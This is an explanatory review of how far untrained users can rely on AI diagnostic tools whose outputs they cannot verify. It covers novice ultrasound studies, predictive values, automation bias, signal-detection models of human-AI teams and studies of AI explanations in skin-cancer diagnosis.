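# Reliability of AI decision support when users cannot check its outputs

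## What it takes to check an AI tool's output

AI decision support tools take in information about a patient, such as a list of symptoms or a scan, and return a diagnosis, a measurement or a rating of urgency. In a hospital, the person who receives the output can often do the task without the tool, and can overrule it. Other people use these tools for tasks they could not do alone, such as volunteers, community health workers, patients at home and nurses new to the equipment. The user is the person who runs the tool and acts on its output, and an untrained operator is a user with little or no training in the clinical task. How far an untrained operator can rely on the tool depends partly on how often it is wrong and partly on whether anyone can notice its errors.

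In Tunisia, Tromp, Sarra and colleagues (2023, *Nurse-led home-based detection of cardiac dysfunction by ultrasound*) sent novice nurses with a handheld ultrasound probe to the homes of 94 people with suspected heart failure. Seven nurses took a one-day course, and five reached the standard for taking part. While the nurse scanned, software on the device gave cues for tilting, turning and moving the probe, and graded the picture. A second program then used the uploaded images to estimate the size of the left atrium and the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The researchers counted a heart as abnormal if the ejection fraction was below 50% or the atrium was enlarged.

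When the tool reports an abnormal result, the nurse cannot check it, because she can neither read the scan she made nor work out the tool's number herself. Among the 65 patients with a usable result from both the nurse's scan and a cardiologist's scan in a clinic, an abnormal result was right 52% of the time and a normal one 98% of the time. The sample is small (the 52% could plausibly be anything from 30% to 74%), but on these figures about half of the abnormal results were false, and the nurse could not tell which. The patients could not tell either, and they trusted the nurse's scan as much as the doctor's.

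### Three ways to check

Checking means judging whether a particular output is right. A user can do that using her own knowledge, other evidence at hand, or later results.

A cardiologist can act as a safeguard on an AI tool because of her own knowledge. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that a person can verify a recommendation only if she knows enough about the task to recognise a solution. For example, someone who has not solved a maze can still confirm a path drawn through it, as long as she knows what counts as a valid path. Recognising an answer takes less skill than finding one, so a supervisor can catch mistakes in work that she would be slow to do herself. It still takes some skill, and the courses that come with these tools are short. Wadie (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable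 imaging. In the six that reported how long nonspecialists had trained, the median was one hour.

A person can learn to hold a probe in an hour or a day. Reading the result is harder, partly because ultrasound produces artefacts, shapes in the picture that correspond to nothing in the body. Huh and Park (2026), in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, list failure to recognise artefacts among the causes of misdiagnosis. The device gives its operator one signal, a green light that comes on when the picture is adequate. Huang, Koh and colleagues (2024) describe this light in *Point-of-care AI-enhanced novice echocardiography for screening heart failure (PANES-HF)*, which tested the same probe and software with a single novice in Singapore. The light indicates only picture quality, and an adequate picture can still yield a wrong measurement.

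A user who cannot read the scan may be able to check it against other evidence. The Tunisian nurses carried a portable blood test for NT-proBNP, a substance whose level tends to rise in heart failure. The test was a weak check, because it was positive in 59% of the people whose hearts were normal by the study's definition. If the scan and the blood test err independently, an abnormal scan with a 52% chance of being right has a little over a 60% chance after a positive blood test and about a 26% chance after a negative one. The blood test therefore helps but is not conclusive, and the nurse would need to know those error rates to use it at all. The cardiologist's scan, which was better evidence, followed within five days of the home visit. That may be soon enough for suspected heart failure, but it is too late for an ambulance crew deciding where to drive.

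A user can learn how far to rely on a tool's next answer from how earlier cases turned out, but only if she hears about the outcomes. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, Kästner, Lücker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 428 ambulance staff in Germany, most of them in one north-eastern state. About a third received no feedback on their work. Among emergency physicians, 57.5% heard at least occasionally how a patient's treatment went on after the handover, compared with 14% to 29% of other staff, depending on their grade. In Britain, according to *Missed opportunities of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* (2025), crews particularly wanted to hear about patients they had not taken to hospital. Those are also the patients for whom crews are least likely to find out that a "not urgent" assessment was wrong.

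### Users who do not check and users who cannot

A user may accept an AI tool's wrong answer because they had no way to catch the error, or because they had a way and did not use it. Much of the research on automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself) deals with professionals who have at least some way to check.

Even among professionals, how much they know makes a large difference to how well they can check an AI tool's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still rated 20% of the mammograms correctly. Very experienced radiologists rated 46% correctly, so they were still wrong on more than half.

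A user's knowledge also fails as a check when the user and the tool tend to make the same mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomized simulation, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave it themselves in 57% of cases. When the tool ran in the background and physicians could not see its output, they still gave its wrong diagnosis in 40% of cases, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the agreement with the tool's errors may therefore have had nothing to do with deference.

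*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses, that comes closer to the position of the nurse with the probe. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The article suggests that they may have done so because the recommendations were hard to verify independently, looked plausible, or saved effort. The study did not test the first explanation against the other two, but it does show that lower trust does not reliably lead to rejection.

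The usual advice to users is to stay vigilant. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) is typical in advising clinicians to make their own assessment first, then verify the output against the patient's examination, physiology and clinical course. Only someone who can examine a patient and interpret the findings can follow this advice, and even among such people its record is modest. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) concluded that the interventions tested up to then, including ones aimed at verification, had had little success. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI support, telling people about system errors increased some measures of checking but did not improve their choices, and making them responsible for the decision improved neither checking nor choices.

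The nurse in Tunisia cannot verify the tool's output. Fok and Weld argue that a person who cannot verify a recommendation can only trust it blindly or disregard it. This is not an experimental result, but some simple arithmetic supports it, which requires a few definitions.

### The measures of accuracy

Researchers score a tool against a reference standard, the best available way to determine the truth. For the heart scans, that was the cardiologist's examination. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition.

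None of these is quite what the user needs. She does not know who has the condition. She has an answer, and she wants to know the chance that it is right, which is its predictive value. For a positive answer, with sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$:

$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

The numerator counts the people whom the tool flags correctly, and the denominator counts everyone it flags. Similarly, the predictive value of a negative answer is the share of cleared people whom the tool cleared correctly. Because $p$ appears in the formula, a tool's predictive value depends on the population in which people use it.

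Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a tool labels a thousand outputs "80% certain" and about 800 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. *Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* applies the term to the match between a clinician's confidence and actual accuracy, and notes that hearing about patient outcomes may improve calibration. A user who never hears about outcomes has little basis for adjusting their confidence.

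### One tool in two places

Suppose a tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests two groups of 10,000 people, one in which 2% have the condition and one in which 20% do.

| | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 190 | 1,900 |
| Missed | 10 | 100 |
| People without the condition | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 980 | 800 |
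| Correctly cleared | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| Chance that a positive is right | 16% | 70% |
| Chance that a negative is right | 99.9% | 98.6% |

The user sees the same screen in both places. In the first, five out of six alarms are false. In the second, most alarms are real, but ten times as many sick people go home with an all-clear. A confidence score would not necessarily help, because a tool calibrated where prevalence was 20% might label a positive result "70% likely" even in the place where the true probability is 16%.

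Published results show the same effect. In *Smarter FoCUS* (Kane, Borgeson and colleagues, 2026), people with no clinical or imaging experience took a four-hour workshop and then scanned 496 adults whose doctors had referred them for a heart scan. The target was an ejection fraction below 40%. Software read the images, and experts reviewed the 15.1% of scans that it read as abnormal or could not interpret. With expert review included, the procedure had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 95.4%, and a positive was right 54% of the time. Munir, Cai and Cai (2026) recalculated the 54% for other populations in *Generalizability and validation considerations in AI-guided novice focused cardiac ultrasound*. A positive would be right 70% of the time where 10% of people have the condition, and 17–30% of the time in unselected community screening, where prevalence is 1–2%.

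The Tunisian and Singaporean studies allow a similar comparison, since they used the same probe and software and both reported on an ejection fraction below 50%. A positive result was right 53% of the time in Tunisia, where about 13% of patients had the condition, and 78.5% of the time in Singapore, where 27% did. With the Tunisian sensitivity and specificity but the Singaporean prevalence, a positive result would be right 73% of the time, so most of the gap comes from the difference in prevalence rather than from how well people scanned.

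The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, and they may not. Munir and colleagues point out that patients referred for a heart scan differ from the general public in body build, other illnesses and the kind of heart disease they have, and that these differences affect both the images and the software. The predictive values for community screening are therefore estimates from hospital data, and the real ones could be worse.

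The table also shows that users would learn about missed cases slowly from later results, even with perfect follow-up. At 2% prevalence the tool misses one person in every 1,000 it examines, so a nurse who scanned five people a day would have her first missed case, on average, after 200 working days. In the Tunisian study the nurses did between 1 and 29 scans each.

Caution improves results only when the user can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Suppose a wary user at 2% prevalence disregards half of the positives without being able to tell which are right. On average, she discards 95 true positives along with 490 false ones. The positives she keeps are still right 16% of the time, but the number of sick people who go without help rises from 10 to 105. A cardiologist who could recognise half of the false positives from the images, and who kept all the true ones, would raise the share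 of correct positives to 28% without missing any more sick people.

If users cannot catch an AI tool's errors, another part of the system must. A remote specialist could do this, but much depends on which scans are sent for review. In the procedure that Kane and colleagues tested, no one reviewed scans that the software read as normal, so patients it missed were not caught. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for diabetes clinics: novices scan, experienced sonographers review the images and the AI reports remotely, and any abnormal or incomplete study leads to a full heart scan. Scans that the AI reads as normal are therefore checked too, but this takes up the specialist time that the tool was supposed to save.

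## How users rely on advice they cannot check

When no specialist reviews an AI tool's output, the user must decide whether to act on it. If she cannot judge the output itself, she has to decide on other grounds, such as how well the tool seems to have done so far or how sure she feels of her own impression. Overreliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Underreliance can easily do more damage when the tool is fairly accurate, though overreliance gets most of the attention.

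### Joint accuracy

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a heart is normal or abnormal. Let $a$ be the tool's accuracy, $r$ the chance that the user follows the tool when it is right, and $w$ the chance that she follows it when it is wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves her with the right one, so the share of final decisions that are correct is

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

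The first term counts the right outputs she follows, and the second counts the wrong outputs she rejects. With a tool that is 90% accurate:

| What the user does | Follows when right | Follows when wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every output | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows 95% of outputs, right or wrong | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Follows 90% of outputs, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 82% |
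| Follows nearly all right outputs and half of the wrong ones | 98% | 50% | 93% |

The user who follows 90% of outputs does worst of the four, even though her rate of reliance matches the tool's accuracy. Only the user who can tell right outputs from wrong ones does better than the tool.

How well does she have to tell them apart? She improves on the tool if the wrong outputs she rejects outnumber the right ones she rejects, which means

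$$\frac{1-w}{1-r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A user needs more skill to improve on a more accurate tool. If the tool is 90% accurate, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. If it is 99% accurate, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

People who cannot check a system's predictions can accept most of the wrong ones. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people saw a question-answering system's predictions, with or without the background information needed to judge them. Without it, they agreed with 89% of the right predictions and 61% of the wrong ones, so they were about 3.5 times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a right one. If users treated a 90% accurate yes/no tool the same way, their final answers would be 84% accurate. They would be more accurate than the tool only if its accuracy were below about 78%.

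Background information made people agree with wrong predictions much less often, while their agreement with right ones stayed at about 88%. With a 90% accurate tool, someone who accepted 88% of the right predictions and rejected every wrong one would score about 89%, slightly less than if she had accepted every prediction. These rates come from question answering and may not carry over to diagnosis.

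The formula has two limits that matter in medicine. When there are many possible diagnoses, rejecting a wrong one does not identify the right one, so the second term shrinks. Accuracy also treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. The earlier tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right about 90% of the time when 2% of people have the condition. A user who ignored it and declared everyone healthy would be right 98% of the time but would miss every sick person.

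### Combining two judgements

Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate how much a user's own impression could add. It models a judge, whether a person or a tool, as receiving noisy evidence that tends to be stronger when the condition is present. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence from sick people and the average from healthy people, in standard deviations of the noise. A judge with a $d'$ of zero is guessing. If half the people are sick and the judge sets the cut-off midway between the two averages, a $d'$ of 0.3 gives 56% correct, 2.0 gives 84% and 2.5 gives 89%.

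Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, applied the theory to a group that combines its members' evidence as well as possible. For two judges whose errors are independent, the result is

$$d'_{team} = \sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2}$$

The best way to combine the two judges' evidence is to multiply each judge's evidence by that judge's $d'$ and add the results. The average sums for sick and healthy people then differ by $d_1'^2 + d_2'^2$, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2}$. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a combined $d'$ of $\sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2}$.

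Even when users combine their judgement with a tool's perfectly, the benefit depends on their own skill. If the tool has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5, an untrained user with a sensitivity of 0.3 raises the combined figure to only 2.52. Accuracy goes from 89.4% to 89.6%, a change nobody would notice. A skilled user with a sensitivity of 2.0 raises the combined figure to 3.20, or about 94.5% accuracy, which removes almost half of the tool's errors.

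Users may not combine their own impressions with the tool's output perfectly. Suppose each user gives the two equal weight. The skilled user loses very little, because her team still reaches a $d'$ of 3.18. The untrained operator's team falls to 1.98, or about 84% correct, so the patient would have been better off if the operator had relied on the tool alone. With equal weights, a user improves on this tool only if her own $d'$ is above about 1.04, which means being right about 70% of the time unaided.

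The same calculation shows how good an aid must be to help its user. Wickens and Dixon argued in 2007 that an imperfect aid can still leave its operator better off than working alone. Under ideal weighting, any independent aid better than chance helps. Under equal weighting, the aid needs a $d'$ of at least 41% of the user's. For the user with a $d'$ of 2.0, that means an aid that is right about two-thirds of the time by itself, and for the untrained operator, almost any aid better than chance would be enough.

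The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for sick and healthy people.
- Each judge passes on how strong the evidence is, so a tool that reports only "abnormal" or "normal" gives the team less to work with.
- Someone knows both values of $d'$ and can set the weights. A user who never hears about outcomes knows neither.
- The two judges err independently.

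Independence is often doubtful. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, include the correlation between members' observations among the things that determine how well an ideal group performs. For two judges whose noise has correlation $\rho$, the standard result is

$$d'_{team} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2 - 2\rho\, d_1' d_2'}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If the tool's and the user's errors have a correlation of 0.5, a tool scoring 2.5 and a user scoring 2.0 score only 2.65 together. At a correlation of 0.8, they score 2.5, so the skilled user adds nothing. In simulated consultations, physicians who had not seen the AI's wrong diagnosis often gave the same one, which suggests that sizeable correlations do occur.

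McCarley (2020) compared real teams of a person and an automated aid with models of this kind, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. Participants had to detect a signal with and without the aid, which gave a yes/no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was correct about 93% of the time ($d'$ = 3). The teams performed close to the least efficient of the models and used their combined information much less well than pairs of people did. McCarley interpreted this as strong underuse of the aid, so people do not simply accept whatever a machine recommends.

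### Misuse, disuse and trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse." They also describe "abuse," in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for human performance and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Assigning a nurse to catch an AI's errors on a scan she cannot read would arguably be abuse in this sense.

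*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the automation. An operator may therefore trust a device and still not use it because she is short of time.

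They distinguish several ways trust can fit or fail to fit the automation. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely trust changes as capability changes. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. If a nurse trusted the system's outputs equally on clear and poor scans, she could be well calibrated on average but have no resolution. She would be like the user in the table who follows 90% of outputs and gets 82% right.

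People who can check advice do not necessarily trust it much more when it is right than when it is wrong, either. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answers were right half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some always checked, and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing views of chatbots than on anything about the answer. Some of those who always checked had wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

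Descriptions of where a system tends to fail might give users better resolution than general warnings that an AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people treat false but plausible AI answers. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer and still act on it. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study of medical students making diagnoses, such a warning did not change how much they followed the advice. Descriptions of specific weaknesses looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. This fits the arithmetic above, since a general warning lowers $r$ and $w$ together while a specific one could lower $w$ alone.

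### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A single level of trust also doesn't distinguish between positive and negative outputs. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) uses the example of a cockpit system that warns a pilot about ice in the carburettor, which can cause the engine to fail. Meyer calls it "compliance" when the pilot acts on the warning, and "reliance" when the pilot assumes that all is well because the warning is off. Most researchers use "reliance" for both.

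Normal and abnormal results deserve different amounts of trust. In the Tunisian study, the device's normal heart scan results were nearly always right, but its abnormal results were right only about half the time. A nurse who trusted all the device's results equally would trust abnormal results too much or normal results too little.

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. At 2% prevalence, the example tool's alarms are right only 16% of the time, but sending the patient for a full examination is the better choice if finding one sick person justifies more than about five unnecessary referrals. The user does not have to believe the alarm, but someone has to have worked out that trade-off for her, because people seem to do it poorly on their own. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports that participants did not make the best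 use of a warning system's information, whether or not it was valid.

The resulting errors also differ. In their work on automation bias, Skitka and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the automation did not prompt her. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) similarly associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, and they study both at the first failure after a run of correct performance. A false "normal" on a heart scan has elements of both, because the nurse receives a definite wrong answer and no prompt to refer the patient.

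Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They trace many false alarms to designers who balance them against misses without considering how rare the condition is. At 2% prevalence, the first five alarms would all be false for about four in ten users of the example tool. It would be understandable if these users stopped acting on the alarms, even though the tool would be performing as expected from its sensitivity and specificity.

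The feedback that users get could make this worse. A false alarm leads to a further examination, and the user may hear the result, but she may never learn of a missed case, such as an ambulance patient left at home. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that some decisions prevent anyone from seeing the outcome, as when a college rejects an applicant and never learns how that student would have done. A user who hears only about false alarms could come to distrust positive outputs while trusting negative ones as much as before. In screening for a dangerous condition, both attitudes lead to missed cases.

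### Judging a tool without feedback

Laboratory experiments often give participants more information than users have in practice. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports a user study in which participants learned after each question whether the answer was correct. The paper cautions that they could therefore quickly work out whether the model was reliable. Users outside the lab may never find out. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that only a few studies have examined how people rely on AI when they get little feedback on its performance, and cites Lu and Yin as an example.

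Lu and Yin suspected that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. In their first experiment, 301 online workers read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction they saw a model's answer and could change their own, but they never learned whether either answer was right. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and unsure about the last 10.

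Each worker saw one of three versions of the model. On the first 20 cases each version was right 14 times, but one agreed with the majority of people on all 20, one on 14 and one on 8. On the last 10 cases all versions gave identical answers, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier agreement. People who had seen more agreement followed the model more. Those who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. The pattern held whether the model was right or wrong.

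Most people were confidently wrong on 6 of the first 20 cases. The version that always agreed with them made the same six mistakes. The version that agreed least got all six right, and its mistakes were on cases that people could have handled themselves. People relied most on the version that always agreed, although it could teach them the least. In signal detection terms, relying on advice because it agrees favors sources whose errors correlate with the user's own, which reduces the value of a second opinion.

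A user can judge a tool's accuracy by how often it agrees with her only if she is usually right. Suppose she is right on a share $u$ of cases, the tool is right on a share $a$, and their errors are independent. They then agree on a share $ua + (1-u)(1-a)$. A user who is right 84% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate tool in 77% of cases and with a 70% accurate tool in 64%, so after enough cases she could tell them apart. An untrained operator who is right 56% of the time agrees with the better tool in 55% of cases and with the worse one in 52%. She would need thousands of cases to see the difference reliably, and until then she would have no reason to suspect that her impression was worthless.

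In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, participants relied more on the model if they had been told the higher figure, and their earlier agreement with the model had no clear effect. This is encouraging for people who write instructions for such tools, but 20 cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and a figure from one population may be wrong for another. Lu and Yin also warn against this kind of overgeneralisation.

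Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people, comes closest to the situation of an untrained operator. It separately varied whether people felt sure or unsure on cases where the model agreed with them and on cases where it disagreed. Lu and Yin analysed 308 of the participants to keep the overall amount of agreement comparable between groups. Disagreements on cases people felt sure about reduced reliance among those who had mostly felt sure when the model agreed with them, but made no significant difference among those who had mostly felt unsure when it agreed. Lu and Yin infer that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. For example, a nurse who cannot read a heart scan may still be right that her patient looks very ill.

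Not every experiment finds that people rely more on an algorithm that has agreed with them. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. By switching between two models of similar accuracy, they made the algorithm agree with each participant on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. Among the 493 participants who passed the attention checks, the amount of agreement had virtually no effect on how often they followed the algorithm later. More agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only if they had received no feedback on outcomes.

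Two differences in design may explain the conflict. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, while Lu and Yin's first experiment varied it on cases where they were sure. People may learn little from agreement on a case where they feel they are guessing. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the model was well calibrated and explained what that meant, which may have had a similar effect to the accuracy figure in Lu and Yin's second experiment. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Both studies used online workers and tasks that did not involve patients, so the size of any effect among nurses or ambulance crews is unknown. The rise in confidence is the more worrying result for untrained operators, since participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases.

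### Whether experience changes reliance

By these figures, the least experienced users should gain most from a good tool. An untrained operator who is right 56% of the time would be right 89% of the time if she always followed a tool with a $d'$ of 2.5. A skilled user who is right 84% of the time could reach 94.5% at best. But because the untrained operator's gain comes from always following the tool, she also repeats every error it makes.

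Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than less experienced ones, though results differed between studies.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. The students who started out weakest gained most, but some of their larger gain could be an artefact, because people who score badly once tend to score better on a second attempt anyway, and the strongest students had little room to improve. The students had also attended a lecture on AI's limitations beforehand.

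Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the chatbot had influenced them. Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy fell both reported more influence than those whose accuracy had not changed. The students could tell that the chatbot had influenced their answers, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

Whether wrong advice misleads novices more than experts depends partly on how a study measures it. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced radiologists rated 46% correctly. Suppose that without any suggestion the two groups would have rated 50% and 80% correctly. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered the novices' accuracy by 30 percentage points and the experts' by 34. Experts get more right unaided, so their accuracy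 can fall further. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from similar behaviour if one counts final errors and the other counts the drop from unaided performance. This may account for some of the inconsistency that Jackson and colleagues found.

Medical qualifications and AI training do not fully protect doctors from being misled by incorrect AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group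 with error-free recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. It also did not compare junior with senior doctors. If the whole difference in first-choice diagnoses came from the three altered cases, the physicians' accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower, but they still got most of them right. A user who followed every recommendation would have got all three wrong.

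The prediction that untrained people gain most also assumes that the tool is equally accurate whoever uses it. This may be false for a chatbot, because its answers depend on what the user types. Blanchard and colleagues discuss one trial on this point with members of the public. In that trial, people using AI models identified medical conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual sources.

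## Explanations, confidence scores and the order of advice

Designers try to help users judge an AI tool's outputs by having the tool explain its answer, state a confidence level, or withhold the answer until the user has made her own guess. Because these features don't teach medicine, they can help an untrained operator only if she can use them without medical knowledge.

### Lay people judging moles

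Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Each participant judged 12 photographs, once with an AI's prediction and once without. The photographs came from a set in which half showed melanoma. The AI always got ten of the twelve right (83.3%).

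Participants saw the prediction in one of four forms:

- the prediction alone, with the model's confidence in it
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had contributed most to the prediction
- similar photographs that carried the same label as the prediction
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. Someone who copied every AI prediction would have scored 83.3%, so participants got a little less than half of the improvement that copying would have given them.

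Most of the gain came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. Since the photographs were split equally between moles and melanomas, accuracy on melanomas can only have risen by about one point. With the AI's help, people raised fewer false alarms but recognised hardly any more cancers.

The effect also depended heavily on whether the AI was right. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the two before it, as explained below.

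| What participants saw | Overall | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The main figures did not change on publication. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 from the journal article, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, gives about 13% and 21%. The differences in overall accuracy between the four forms could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, however, the written explanation reduced accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did.

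A separate model made each prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote an explanation to justify it. In one case the AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person would have no way to know that it was misleading here. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

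### When help turns to harm

Let $G$ be the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and $L$ the loss when it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of cases, it changes the user's accuracy by $aG - (1-a)L$ on average. This is zero when

$$a^* = \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With written explanations, $a^*$ is 21.1 divided by 34.5, or about 61%. With the bare prediction, it is 14.6 divided by 23.2, or about 63%. A tool with accuracy below $a^*$ would leave lay people worse off than no tool. The AI in the experiment was well above both thresholds, so people gained overall even though each wrong prediction hurt them more than a right one helped.

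The written explanation made both effects about half as large again, yet it hardly moved the break-even. A simple model shows why. Suppose a user is right on a share $h$ of cases unaided, whether or not the AI is right about them, and suppose that when she disagrees with the AI she switches to its answer with probability $s$. She gains $s(1-h)$ when the AI is right and loses $sh$ when it is wrong, so

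$$a^* = \frac{sh}{s(1-h)+sh} = h$$

A more persuasive explanation makes a user switch to the tool's answer more often. This increases the benefit of a tool that is more accurate than she is and the harm of one that is less accurate, but it doesn't change how accurate a tool must be to help her. An explanation could lower that threshold only if it made her switch more readily to right answers than to wrong ones.

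The break-even values in the table are somewhat below the participants' unaided accuracy of 69.7%. Either people were a little selective about when they switched, or they were already less accurate on the photographs that the AI got wrong.

These break-even figures are rough. They assume that $G$ and $L$ would stay the same with a less accurate AI, but its mistakes might be cruder and easier for lay people to spot. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, so each estimate of the loss is based on about 310 judgements, and the gap between 61% and 63% means little. The calculation also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm.

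### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians typed their three most likely diagnoses for each photograph, rather than choosing between two labels, and the photographs covered more than 30 skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% of the time with it. The AI's wrong predictions made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

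Expertise may well have helped, but the two groups' results cannot show that it did, and Xu and colleagues say the two studies are not directly comparable. The lay participants were right about 70% of the time unaided, so they had many right answers to abandon when the AI was wrong, while the physicians had very few. If the physicians were initially right on 11.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, deferring to it could have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points.

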